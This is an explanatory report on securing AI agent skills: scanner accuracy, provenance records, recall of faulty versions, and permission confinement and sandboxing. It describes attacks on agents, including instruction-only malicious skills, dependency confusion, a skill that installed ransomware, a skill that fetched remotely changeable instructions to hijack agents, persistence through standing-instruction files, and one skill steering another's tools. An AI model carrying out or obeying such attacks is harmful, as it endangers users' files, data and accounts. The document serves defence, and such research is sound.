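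These verdicts can't show which scanner is right, because ClawScan received the scanners' results before deciding. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while SkillSpector flagged only 14 (6.8%), far below the rate at which it flags skills in general. Koc and colleagues explain that SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and capabilities, not malware. That might explain why it flags malicious skills no more often than others, but not why it flags them much less often. Part of the gap may arise because the count treats missing and failed scans as having found nothing.

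### Measured accuracy

A useful test has to measure both how many malicious skills a scanner catches and how many harmless ones it flags. One tool in MalSkillBench flagged all 3,944 malicious skills, but also all 4,000 harmless ones.

Of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench, 3,214 came from the model that wrote attacks for the team. Another 703 were real skills from ClawHub, and 27 came from the scanners' own test files. The table shows some of the results along with those of SkillLite, a newer scanner, and SCS:

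| Scanner | Test set | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | MalSkillBench | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Cisco, rules only | MalSkillBench | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Cisco, with a language model | MalSkillBench | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | MalSkillBench | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Sentry, with a language model | MalSkillBench | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| SkillLite | MalSkillBench | 86.9% | 5.1% |
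| SkillLite | 157 real malicious skills, 299 harmless | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| SCS, average over five models | 117 malicious skills, 117 harmless | 95.2% | about 24% |

Scanners that didn't use a language model missed most of the attacks, while most of the scanners that did use one flagged many harmless skills. Reading a password or installing a program can be part of an attack or part of a skill's legitimate task, so a scanner has to use the context to distinguish the two.

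Most scanners were worse at catching attacks written in plain text. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% of the attacks that used code but only 75% of those that used instructions alone. It caught 36% of the skills that slip biased or false content into an agent's answers, similar to the financial adviser on ClawHub that always recommended products for a commission. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the instruction-only attacks. Guo and colleagues' results therefore don't support the claim in their abstract that the strongest scanner collapses on such attacks.

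VirusTotal's rates depend heavily on which skills it is tested on. It caught only 21.6% of all malicious skills in MalSkillBench but 87.9% of the 703 real ones. Most of the real ones deliver known kinds of malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. It caught only 9.1% of the real skills that steal credentials directly. The real skills also came from public security reports, so VirusTotal had had time to learn about them. Its very low false-alarm rate also makes it look better than it is, because the harmless skills had all passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

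*SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses a small language model on the user's own computer, so that private code doesn't have to leave the company. Fixed programs first collect evidence, such as a line that reads a password. The model then infers from SKILL.md what the skill should need to do and compares the evidence with that. On one benchmark, the scanner caught 96.1% of malicious skills with this comparison and 29.2% without it.

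SkillLite has the best balance of the scanners in the table, but it still missed about a quarter of the 157 real skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious by running them. Another scanner, SkillWard, caught 60.7% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench but only 7.1% of these 157. A good result on one test set is therefore weak evidence of how a scanner will do on another.

SCS wrongly flagged 24% of harmless skills. Zhao and colleagues don't report this false-alarm rate, but it follows from their other figures. Half of their test skills were harmless, so an accuracy of 85.6% and a detection rate of 95.2% mean that SCS passed 2 × 85.6 − 95.2 = 76% of the harmless ones. Despite SCS's fixed rules, the rate varied with the model, from about 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 29% with GPT-5.4.

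### Why most alarms are false

Even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 160 out of 100,000 skills are malicious, which is close to the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed in their sample. A scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 152 | 8 | 160 |
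| Harmless | 4,992 | 94,848 | 99,840 |
| Total | 5,144 | 94,856 | 100,000 |

Only 152 of the 5,144 alarms are right, or about 3%. In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*p* · *d* / (*p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

In the registry, 3.0% of the same scanner's alarms would be right, compared with 95% in a benchmark where half the skills are malicious. Catching every malicious skill would raise the registry figure only to 3.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 23%. Sentry's scanner, which caught the most malicious skills in the table, would raise about 23,500 alarms at its measured rates, of which 157 would be right.

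Reviewing the 5,144 alarms at ten minutes each would take a person about 860 hours. A second, independent check with the same error rates would cut the alarms to 394, of which 144 would be correct, and the review time to 66 hours. However, it would also raise missed malicious skills from 8 to about 16. Real checks are also not independent, because both are likely to flag the same legitimate skills, such as a password manager.

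It therefore makes sense to run the quick checks on every skill and save the slower ones for skills that look suspicious. Pattern scanning should come first and can block known malware immediately, but skills that pass it still need the next check. In MalSkillBench, Cisco's rules alone missed 64% of the malicious skills. A language model should therefore read every skill that isn't already blocked. The scanners that Ou and colleagues timed on MalSkillBench took between 12 and 97 seconds per skill to do this. Test runs and human review can then concentrate on the flagged skills. People should also review a random sample of the others to find out what the early checks miss.

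Zhao and colleagues used stages like these on 66,157 ClawHub skills from April 2026. SCS flagged 2,473 skills, which the team ran under observation and reviewed by hand, confirming 627 as malicious. That is about a quarter of the flagged skills, far more than the 3% in the invented example. The share was higher partly because malicious skills were more common in this collection, where two publishers had uploaded 552 of them. SCS also flagged only about 2.8% of the skills that the team did not confirm as malicious, compared with 24% of the harmless skills in its benchmark. A false-alarm rate measured on a small benchmark can therefore differ greatly from the rate on a real registry. The number of malicious skills among the 63,684 that SCS did not flag is unknown.

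### Looking at the surrounding repository

Registries have flagged far more skills than are likely to be malicious. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that 46.8% of skills were flagged on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. If nearly half of all skills have a warning, users will probably start to ignore the warnings.

The scanners also differed in which skills they flagged. Five of them checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, and 8,402 skills received a warning from at least one scanner. Of these, 6,032 received a warning from only one scanner and 33 from all five.

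Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many alarms were false because the scanners looked at each skill in isolation. A skill that runs commands on a server may look dangerous alone but make sense inside a project for managing servers. The team drew a random sample of 3,000 skills that two scanners had both flagged, and could check 2,887 of them together with their GitHub repositories. A language model read parts of each skill, the project's introduction and up to three other files, then judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 skills (0.52%) remained suspicious. Checking the full sample cost about $24, so a registry could afford to do this regularly.

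The result suggests that most of these alarms were false, but 0.52% probably underestimates the remaining risk. It covers only the 15 cases where the skill fitted its project but the project looked suspicious. Another 121 cases (4.2%) had a low overall score because the skill fitted its project poorly or the project was not well established, but the team did not treat that alone as suspicious. Two researchers also reviewed 18 of the repositories and considered all of them harmless. However, even if about 15% of the repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none.

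The 0.52% also does not apply to the 46.8% on ClawHub. The team left ClawHub's skills out of this step because those skills had no GitHub repository to compare with, and most of the known malicious skills appeared on ClawHub.

An attacker can also supply a convincing repository. The Paperclip copies on skills.sh included the original project's entire code, so a check that a skill fits its repository might well have passed them. Detecting the fraud required knowing that the repository belonged to someone else.

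## Recording where a skill came from, and recalling it

A scanner's result for a skill applies only to the exact files it examined. Someone who installs monthly-report a month later needs to confirm that their copy contains the same files, and if someone later finds a fault, the publisher has to find every copy. Both tasks depend on provenance, the record of who or what made a skill, from what, and how it reached the user.

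### What each record proves

Suppose a company called Acme publishes version 1.3 of a skill called monthly-report. An author can put the same version number on different files, but a user whose copy matches the SHA-256 digest Acme published has exactly the files Acme published. The digest doesn't show who made the files, and an attacker who replaces a skill on a website can also replace the digest next to it. A reworded copy of a harmful skill can do the same harm but has a different digest, as *skills registry threat models* (2026) points out.

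A signature ties the digest to an identity. Acme computes it with a private key that only Acme has, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs its skills this way. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers the whole folder, including scripts and reference documents, and strict verification fails if anyone has added a file since signing. NVIDIA tells publishers to scan and review a skill before signing it, because "signing does not prove a skill is safe". As Enyedi (2026) recounts in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, attackers broke into the system that the software company SolarWinds used to build its software. About 18,000 organisations then downloaded an update that contained a backdoor and carried a genuine SolarWinds signature.

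Sigstore, a signing system that the software registries npm and PyPI use, avoids long-lived private keys because a thief who steals one can sign files for years before anyone notices. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that soon expires, and signs the files. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log that allows additions but no changes. The log shows when somebody signed and under which account, so Acme could discover signatures it never made, but only if someone checks the log. The log also does not stop a thief who has taken over the account from signing.

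A build record shows how source code became the finished product. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for such records, covers the system that ran the build, the instructions and settings it used, and the digests of the components. With this record, users can reject files that did not come from the expected build system, but it doesn't show that the source code was harmless. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library that nearly 30,000 Linux packages depend on, came from a contributor who had slowly won the maintainers' trust. Many skills also have no build step, because users download the files straight from the author's repository. If an agent wrote the skill, the closest thing to a build is the work the agent did to produce it.

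Pinning, or requesting a fixed version, stops silent updates. GitHub (2026) introduced a command, gh skill, that can pin a skill to a release or an exact commit (a saved state of the repository) and then skips it during updates. Publishers can also make releases unchangeable, even for administrators. Most other tools offer less. In June, *skills registry threat models* reported that "version" usually means whatever is in the repository when the skill is downloaded. Tools that record what they installed typically store the name and version but no digest (a hash of the files). If a registry frees a deleted name after, say, 90 days, a stranger can publish a different monthly-report 1.3, and a user who pinned version 1.3 will get the stranger's files.

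These records can also conflict. GitHub's command writes the source repository and a hash into SKILL.md, so the information stays with the skill when people copy it. But this changes the file, so a signature over the original folder should no longer match. Anyone can also edit the added lines, so they are useful but don't prove where the skill came from.

### The registry's own signature

The signature, the log and the build record do not show which registry delivered a skill. Suppose Acme keeps its skill in a private registry as @acme/monthly-report, and its agents also install skills from a public one. An attacker publishes a skill with the same name on the public registry and gives it a higher version number, 9.0. If the installer checks both registries and picks the highest version, Acme's agents get the attacker's skill. In 2021, the researcher Alex Birsan showed that this attack, known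 as dependency confusion, worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

A valid publisher's signature is not enough here, because the attacker can sign the fake skill too. McCann's *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) therefore adds a second signature:

1. The publisher signs a manifest that includes the digest of the files.
2. The registry checks this signature, recomputes the digest and makes sure that the publisher may use the name @acme. It then signs a statement that it accepted this version at this time.
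3. Acme's installer has a fingerprint of the private registry's key. It rejects any @acme skill without a matching registry signature.

In McCann's own implementation, the checks take a few milliseconds. None of the eight package systems the paper compares requires all of this. NuGet, which distributes packages for Microsoft's .NET, comes closest, but its registry signature is optional and the installer doesn't check it by default.

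McCann's proof that an attack has zero probability of success assumes that nobody can steal the registry's key or change the stored fingerprint. In the basic design, the fingerprint is in the same settings file as the registry's address, so an attacker who can edit that file could replace both with those of their own registry. McCann recommends keeping fingerprints in a separate, protected file. The design also has no way to revoke a publisher's stolen key, and it doesn't protect against lookalike names such as the one the attacker used for the Paperclip copies on skills.sh.

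### When an agent is the author

If Acme's agent wrote version 1.3, Acme's signature says little about how the skill came about. A fuller record might look like this (all details are invented):

```
skill:         monthly-report 1.3, digest 5e0c...
parent:        monthly-report 1.2, digest 91ab...
written by:    model and host, with their versions
tools used:    read file, write file, run command
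source runs:   Lyon shop, September 2026, log digest c27f...
result check:  accounting compared the totals with the ledger
approved by:   nobody
```

A reviewer could see from this that the decimal comma step is based on a single run in one shop and that no person has approved it. If the model later turned out to have a flaw, Acme could look up every skill the model had written.

Kainan and Hershman of JFrog propose a signed record of this kind in *Agentic process evidence* (2026). A program outside the agent's control logs each session, including the prompts, the tool calls and their results. When the work produces an outcome, such as a commit, the program signs a statement that links the outcome to the digests of all the logs behind it. The statement also names the host, an accountable owner and the result. The proposal covers code changes, code reviews and customer support. The format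 should also work for skills, because saving a skill in a repository creates a commit.

With such records, Acme could trace a skill back to the runs that led to it. It could also start from a compromised tool or model, find every log in which it appears, and then find the outcomes that resulted.

However, a record can be valid in this format and still lack much of what Acme needs. The host and the owner are mandatory, but the model, the tools and the human reviewers are optional. The format has no dedicated field for parent skills, although Acme could list them with the other material the agent had read. A valid signature doesn't prove that the log is complete or true, and any session that the program failed to capture is missing. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but report no results from using them.

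Acme may also have to delete logs that contain customers' data. The signed statement would still contain a deleted log's digest, but nobody could use the digest to find out why the agent added the decimal comma step. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from experience, planted behaviour can remain in a skill after someone removes the records it came from. The survey therefore calls for lineage that connects every version to its sources.

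OpenClaw already keeps part of this record. Its *How Skill Workshop works* explains that an agent's draft stays in a separate file and has no effect until someone or something applies it. An update refers to the hash of the skill it is meant to change and goes stale if that skill changes first. OpenClaw stores test results with the exact revision they belong to and also adds them to a log that can't be rewritten. When a background run changes a skill, the user sees a notice and can say "undo" to restore the previous version, but these notices are off by default in messaging channels.

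### Four levels of verification

Even a complete record doesn't establish how far to trust a skill. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes that every skill's manifest state one of four levels of verification. The level determines when the agent must ask a person before doing something it can't undo, such as sending an email or making a payment.

| Level | What somebody has done | Main cost | Approval of irreversible actions |
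|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing, or only signed the skill | Constant interruptions | Every time |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has read the skill and vouches that it does only what its manifest lists | The reviewer's time | Only for actions not on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with destructive agents | A new test for every version | Same as declared |
| Formal | A program has also checked a mathematical proof that the skill keeps to the list | Specialist work | Same as declared |

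Suppose a version of monthly-report emails its report to three managers, and 1,000 deployments run it once a month. At the unverified level, people have to approve 3,000 emails a month, which takes about 17 hours at 20 seconds each. If a reviewer takes an hour to read the skill, and the manifest lists these emails, nobody has to approve them. Metere argues that people who face too many requests start approving them without looking, so fewer requests should also lead to more careful decisions.

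Moving from declared to tested saves no further approvals but provides better evidence. In the test, several agents try to delete and alter files, and the system logs every action it approves and carries out. A program then compares the log with what happened to the files. Over 27,000 runs, this comparison caught every fault and raised no false alarms. But Metere inserted the faults deliberately and chose kinds that the comparison is designed to catch. The result shows that the comparison works as intended, but it doesn't show that the test can tell good skills from bad ones.

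The comparison also covers only which file changed, not what the agent wrote in it. Version 1.3 of monthly-report could reach the tested level even though its sales figures are wrong, because it saves them in the right folder. A formal proof would not catch the error either, since the manifest permits the agent to save a report whether or not its figures are correct.

Metere calls the formal level "aspirational" for now. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes ways to produce such proofs and two risks that would remain even with signing and build records. An attacker could steal the signing key, or an insider could openly declare the permissions the harmful skill needs.

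Any change to a skill also invalidates its test. If an evolution method rewrites monthly-report every night, the skill is unverified each morning until somebody checks it again.

### Certification by people

Enyedi proposes a repository that contains only components people have certified. A submission first goes through automatic checks of its origin and dependencies. People then review its security, run it in a sandbox, and publish it with a level of assurance and a machine-readable description of its inputs, limits and permissions. Agents can choose only from this repository. More than one person has to review each component, so an attacker can't succeed by deceiving a single maintainer, as one did with XZ Utils.

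The proposal is about software components in general, and Enyedi doesn't estimate how much work the reviews would take. ClawHub's published scan data cover 67,453 skills, which allows a rough estimate. If two people spent an hour each on every skill, the reviews would take about 135,000 hours, or 84 years of work at 1,600 hours a year. Reviewing only the most popular tenth would take about eight years of work and cover nearly half of all downloads, going by Xiong and Zhang's figures. But if each of those skills changed once a month and every new version needed a full review, the work would require about 100 full-time reviewers. Certification is therefore most practical for a small number of widely used skills that rarely change.

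Mathematical proof costs much more. Enyedi's main example is seL4, an operating system core whose developers proved about 10,000 lines of code correct. Enyedi considers such proofs far too expensive for most software.

### Recalling version 1.3

Suppose a shop notices in November that its October sales are a thousand times too low, and Acme traces the error to the decimal comma step in version 1.3 of monthly-report. A recall could go like this:

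1. Acme withdraws version 1.3 from its registry so that nobody else installs it.
2. It searches all deployments for the digest of version 1.3. This also finds copies that someone has renamed, as long as the files are unchanged. Deployments that have pinned version 1.3 need particular attention because they skip updates.
3. It ends every session in which an agent has already loaded the skill, because the instructions remain in the context window after the file is gone. Metere lists the removal of skills from running sessions as an open problem.
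4. It checks version 1.2 to make sure that the step was new in 1.3, then looks for the step in all later versions.
5. It looks for skills with other names that derive from any faulty version.
6. It marks the trajectories in which agents used the faulty step. Many of these runs look successful, so an evolution method could otherwise learn the same step from them again.
7. It corrects the reports.

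Steps 4 and 5 require lineage. Let *F*(0) be the set that contains only monthly-report 1.3. Each round of the search then computes

*F*(*k*+1) = *F*(*k*) ∪ *D*(*F*(*k*))

where *D*(*F*(*k*)) contains every skill that has a member of *F*(*k*) as its parent, along with every skill that an agent wrote from a run in which it had loaded a member of *F*(*k*). The search ends when a round adds nothing new.

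Suppose that four other skills contain the faulty step:

| Skill | How it got the step | Record that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| monthly-report 1.4 | An agent revised version 1.3 | Parent |
| quarterly-report 1.0 | An agent adapted monthly-report 1.4 | Parent |
| shop-ranking 1.0 | An agent wrote it from a run that had used monthly-report 1.3 | Source run |
| vat-summary 1.0 | An employee copied the step by hand | None |

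Without lineage records, Acme could search by name, but would find only monthly-report 1.4. Records of parents would also lead it to quarterly-report, and records of source runs to shop-ranking. No record leads to vat-summary, so to find it Acme would have to search the text of all its skills for the faulty step, or run every skill that handles sales figures on a test file that contains 1,250. The same test would show which of the skills found through lineage are faulty, since a later author may have removed the step.

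A few missing links can hide many skills. If one link in ten is missing at random, a skill three links away from version 1.3 has only a 73% chance (0.9^3) of still being connected to it. Losing a link early in the chain also hides every skill after it. In McCann's system, each new version records the digest of its parent, so nobody can alter an old version without breaking the link. But this protects only the links authors declare, and an employee who copies a paragraph by hand is unlikely to declare one.

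### What registries offered in late 2026

Acme can search its own deployments, but if it has also published the skill, the rest of the recall depends on the registries.

ClawHub users can install a specific version of a skill. According to OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation from July 2026, the installer refuses releases that ClawHub has marked as malicious. A separate command checks an installed skill against the registry it came from. It also links to the exact source commit, but only if ClawHub has confirmed the source itself rather than taking the publisher's word for it. The check reports a missing signature but does not fail because of it. Moderators can hide, quarantine or revoke a listing, which stops new installations.

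GitHub's command, released as a preview in April, offers pinning, but GitHub does not verify the skills. NVIDIA signs its own skills and describes this as a public experiment. Its instructions tell users to check the signatures with a certificate downloaded from NVIDIA's skills repository on GitHub. An attacker who took over that repository could replace both a skill and the certificate, so using a certificate obtained earlier is safer.

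These services were ahead of most others. In June, *skills registry threat models* found that signed records of origin were mostly absent for skills, although some registries had them for plugins. Many registries are just lists of repositories, so withdrawing a skill means deleting its entry, which leaves existing copies in place. In March, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) still listed Sigstore-like signing, a public log and build records for skills as future work.

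Warning users is difficult too. Security scanners use a standard identifier, the package URL, to match published warnings to the software on a computer. By June, none of the skill registries had registered a package URL type, so scanners had no standard way to recognise monthly-report 1.3.

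## Limiting what a skill can do when it runs

Some faulty and malicious skills get past every check, so the remaining defence is to limit what a skill can do once an agent follows it. Often no limit is set by default, and a skill usually runs with all the permissions of the agent that loads it. On a personal computer, those are often the user's own permissions.

### One approval for everything

Someone who installs the monthly-report skill probably thinks they have approved a procedure for adding up sales. But while the agent follows the skill, it can take any action its tools allow, including deleting files or sending data, even if the skill doesn't declare that action. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the consent gap. The approval also covers all later sessions, even after the author changes the skill.

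In December 2025, the research team Cato CTRL demonstrated an attack using a skill presented as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files, while the agent received only harmless output. The user had approved the skill once, and that approval did not limit the script to converting images.

One remedy is to tie the approval to a hash of the skill's files, so that any change requires a new approval. That would stop silent updates, but users would have to approve every correction too, which makes careless approvals more likely. A hash also doesn't cover material that the skill fetches while it runs. In June 2026, the company Air Security tested this with a skill whose own files were harmless but referred the agent to a web page that the company controlled. After the skill passed review, the company changed the page, which would not have changed the hash.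 Li and colleagues report that the skill gave the company control of more than 26,000 agents. Air Security also found that 17,822 of 142,836 public skills (12%) rely on outside instructions that somebody could change.

Deleting a skill doesn't necessarily end the harm. Many agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and a skill that can write anywhere can add instructions there that remain after the skill is deleted. Making the file read-only unless the user confirms a change would prevent this and would affect few legitimate skills.

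### Managed environments and users' own machines

What a skill can access depends on where it runs. According to Li and colleagues, skills used through Anthropic's API run in an isolated environment that the company manages, while Claude Code runs them on the user's computer. Claude Code has modes that restrict file and network access, but users have to switch them on, and the modes did not exist when the skill format came out.

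In a managed environment, the ransomware could have encrypted only the files inside that environment. It could not have reached the user's photos or saved passwords unless somebody had uploaded them. But isolation doesn't protect the data a task needs. If the user uploads the order export and the environment allows network access, a malicious script can still send the export elsewhere.

The skill standard leaves these choices to the host, including what to do with a skill's list of pre-approved tools. Claude Code takes the list into account when it authorises tools, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. A company that tests a skill in one and deploys it in the other could rely on a limit that isn't there. Approving some tools in advance also doesn't forbid the rest.

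ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, were much more restricted than skills. Each plugin came with a list of permitted operations, and the model could not call anything else. The plugin's code ran on its provider's servers, not on the user's computer. But writing a plugin took programming skill, and the format could not express a complicated procedure. Few people used plugins, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Skills have fewer restrictions, which makes them easier to write but harder to contain.

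### Comparing each action with a manifest

Capability confinement brings back a binding list. The skill's manifest states what the skill needs, and the host refuses everything else. In its simplest form, monthly-report needs to read one folder and write one file:

```
read:     exports/
write:    reports/2026-09
run:      scripts/totals.py
network:  none
```

Now take the altered copy whose totals.py also sends the order export to an outside website. The host compares each action with the manifest:

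| Action | Permission it needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open the September export | Read exports/ | Allow |
| Start totals.py | Run scripts/totals.py | Allow |
| Send the export to the website | Network | Block |
| Save the report | Write reports/2026-09 | Allow |

The third action is harder to catch than it appears from the table. The agent only asks to run totals.py, which the manifest permits, and the upload happens inside the script, so a host that checks only the agent's requests would miss it. The host can instead run the script in a sandbox without network access, so that the operating system refuses the connection, or examine the script beforehand to work out which permissions it will need. The sandbox is more reliable because it doesn't depend on analyzing the script correctly.

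An author can get a harmful upload through by openly declaring it, which is also a weakness of SkillProbe's comparison of a skill's text and code. But with the upload declared, a reviewer or user can question why a sales report needs network access.

### SkillGuard

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, modelled on Android phone permissions. Each entry in a manifest names a permission, such as reading files or posting to the web, and one of three effects: allow, deny, or ask the user. An entry can also add constraints, such as a folder the skill must stay in. When asked, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session, or refuse. Allowing it for the session keeps the original constraints, so permission to write in one folder does not extend to others.

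SkillGuard intercepts every tool call before the host carries it out. If the call runs a command, a second agent reads the command and any scripts it refers to, and lists the permissions they need. SkillGuard checks those permissions too, and if the analysis fails, it blocks the command. In one test, someone had added a supposed backup step to a skill for editing Word documents. The analysis found that the backup script posted data to the web, which the manifest did not allow, so SkillGuard blocked it.

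Pan and colleagues tested 50 cases, each with a hidden and an obvious version of an attack, on three agents with small models. The attack columns combine both versions, while the task columns cover only the runs with hidden attacks where the legitimate task could be scored:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard | Tasks completed, without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
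|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 67 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 39 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI | 36 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 41 | 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 5 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 29 of 41 | 29 of 41 |
| Total | 108 of 300 | 58 of 300 | 108 of 124 | 100 of 124 |

SkillGuard prevented almost half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It protected Codex CLI best, but Codex CLI was also the only agent that completed less useful work, finishing a fifth fewer tasks than before. The agents used about 25% more tokens on average. Claude Code finished sooner because it tended to stop after a refusal, while Codex CLI looked for another way and took almost twice as long.

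These conditions were favourable in that two of the researchers wrote the manifests by hand from the clean skills, and could run those skills to see what they needed. A public registry would have to rely on skill authors, who may forget a permission or ask for too many. The manifests contain 171 entries at an average of 7.4 per skill, which suggests that the 50 cases used only about 23 distinct skills. The task results also come from attacked skills, so it is unknown how much usefulness ordinary skills would lose.

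Pan and colleagues argue that SkillGuard would protect better in real use than in their test, because the test automatically approved every permission that a manifest listed and a real user might refuse some. That may be true, but SkillGuard also lets users approve actions that are not in the manifest, so a tired user could approve an attack that the test would have blocked.

### Asking whether this task needs the action

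A manifest gives a skill the same permissions for every request. Suppose the manifest for monthly-report lets it email the finished report to three managers. Sending that email is right when the user asks the agent to send the report, but not when the user only wants to see the September figures. SkillGuard would treat the email the same way in both cases.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges each action against the user's request. A sensitive action *a* is over-privileged for a request *p* if

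not authorised(*a*, *p*) or unnecessary(*a*, *p*)

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is unnecessary if the agent can do what the user asked without it. For example, if a user asked one public skill for tracking work sessions for a graph of the past week, the skill would also send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the user's command history. Asking for the graph did not authorise either action, and the skill could have made the graph without them.

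SkillScope does its work before anyone uses the skill:

1. It builds a graph of the actions in the instructions and scripts, and picks out those that don't seem to fit the skill's purpose.
2. A model writes requests that should lead the agent to each suspicious action.
3. The agent carries out each request in an isolated environment, once with the action and once without it.
4. By default, the same model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did the job.
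5. SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the agent takes an over-privileged action only when the request calls for it.

SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills in a set of 200 that people had labelled, and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It then flagged 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%), and a manual check of 300 of these suggests about 94% of the flags were right. Most of these skills may not be malicious, since an author can easily write a procedure that does more than some users want.

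In the test, the rewriting reduced the number of cases of an over-privileged action in a particular task from 472 to 54. All 249 legitimate tasks still worked, whereas deleting the actions left only 144 working, because other requests needed the deleted actions. However, 249 is also the number of generated requests that had successfully triggered the suspicious actions. If these were the same requests, SkillScope had access to the test tasks when it wrote its conditions, and the results may be worse on new requests.

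The definition of "unnecessary" can also cover useful checks. Suppose a skill opens the ledger to check its sales totals. If the totals are right, the report is the same without this step, so the step looks unnecessary. But no other step would catch a shop whose sales are off by a factor of a thousand.

A more basic weakness is that many of the conditions SkillScope adds are sentences in SKILL.md, which work only if the model follows them. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes overlooked a condition in a long skill. SkillScope is therefore useful when a skill does more than its task requires without malicious intent, but it can't replace a sandbox when the skill or something it reads is malicious.

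### Proving that a skill stays within its permissions

Testing covers only the requests somebody thought of. Formal methods try to prove that no run of a skill can exceed its permissions.

SkillFortify, the tool presented in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, uses four levels of access: none, read, write and admin. It estimates from a skill's files which level the skill needs for each of eight resources, including files, the network and the command line. The skill passes if, for every resource *r*,

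needed(*r*) ≤ declared(*r*)

For the altered monthly-report, this might give:

| Resource | Declared | Needed by the original | Needed by the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Write | Write | Write |
| Command line | Write | Write | Write |
| Network | None | None | Write |

The last row fails. The estimates are meant to be too high, so that a skill that passes stays within its limits. But the proof covers only behaviour that the tool's rules recognise. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 96.15%, so it must have missed 20 of the malicious skills. The four levels are also coarse, so permission to write files covers the whole disk, not just the reports folder.

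A second proof shows that, if the sandbox has no flaws, a skill can't gain authority beyond its declared permissions and those it can reach through them. Real sandboxes sometimes have flaws, and the paper presents run-time enforcement only as a design.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* describes how to produce the machine-checked proof that Metere's highest verification level requires. It treats the scripts and the model separately. For each script, a program works out every effect the script could have, without running it, and compares those effects with the manifest. Nobody can do this for the model, so the method assumes that the model may request anything. The host then checks the type of every request and rejects those outside the manifest.

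Finally, a program searches through possible sequences of requests for one that breaks the rules. If the manifest lists |*D*| permissions, and a single symbol stands for everything else, there are

(|*D*| + 1)^*K*

sequences of *K* requests. With three permissions and eight requests, that is 4^8 = 65,536, which is easy to search. With ten permissions, it is about 214 million, which is still feasible. The proof comes with the skill, and the host checks it again at startup, so users don't have to trust whoever produced it.

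This all depends on the host intercepting every request before it takes effect, and on the script analysis missing nothing. The published code has 53 unit tests and a demonstration on one sample skill, so there is little evidence yet of how many public skills could pass.

### How many skills share a sandbox

A sandbox can hold a single skill, everything in a session, or all skills at one trust level. Suppose the agent also has a skill called post-report, which reads the reports folder and publishes a file on the company's website. The choice of sandbox determines what the altered totals.py can reach:

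| Sandbox | What totals.py can reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One per session | Exports, reports and the website | Every skill gets the permissions of all the others |
| One per trust level | The same, if both skills have the same level | Trust doesn't show what a skill needs |
| One per skill | Exports and one report file | More sandboxes to set up, and files to pass between them |

The simplest option is one sandbox per session, but its limits have to be loose enough for every skill in the session. SkillGuard uses permission checks instead of a sandbox but has the same problem. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the skill's permissions to a pool for the whole session and checks every action against that pool. Once post-report is loaded, its permissions could also allow an upload by totals.py, unless a constraint rules out the address.

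Isolating skills by trust level requires only a few sandboxes. A company could sensibly start by denying network access to all unverified skills. But two well-reviewed skills would still share permissions that only one of them needs. Li and colleagues instead suggest matching each skill's isolation to what it declares, which would work only if hosts enforced the declaration. No arrangement helps much with a skill that legitimately needs the whole disk and the open internet.

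Giving each skill its own sandbox is the safest choice for scripts that handle sensitive data. However, the sandboxes restrict only the scripts, because the same model still receives every skill's instructions.

### No wall inside the context window

The model reads a skill's instructions as text, alongside the user's request, other skills and any web pages the agent has opened. Nothing in this text reliably separates instructions from material the agent should only read. Databases had a similar problem when a customer could type a command into a form and the database would run it. Developers solved it by sending their own commands separately from the customer's data, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Li and colleagues point out that skills have no such separation.

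One skill's text can therefore influence what the agent does with another skill's permissions. Even if post-report's script has no bugs and runs in its own sandbox, a sentence in another skill can cause the agent to publish the wrong file with it. The sandbox handles this as an ordinary request from post-report, and the host can't trace it to the sentence that caused it. The other skill doesn't have to be in use, because hosts load the descriptions of all installed skills into the model's context at startup.

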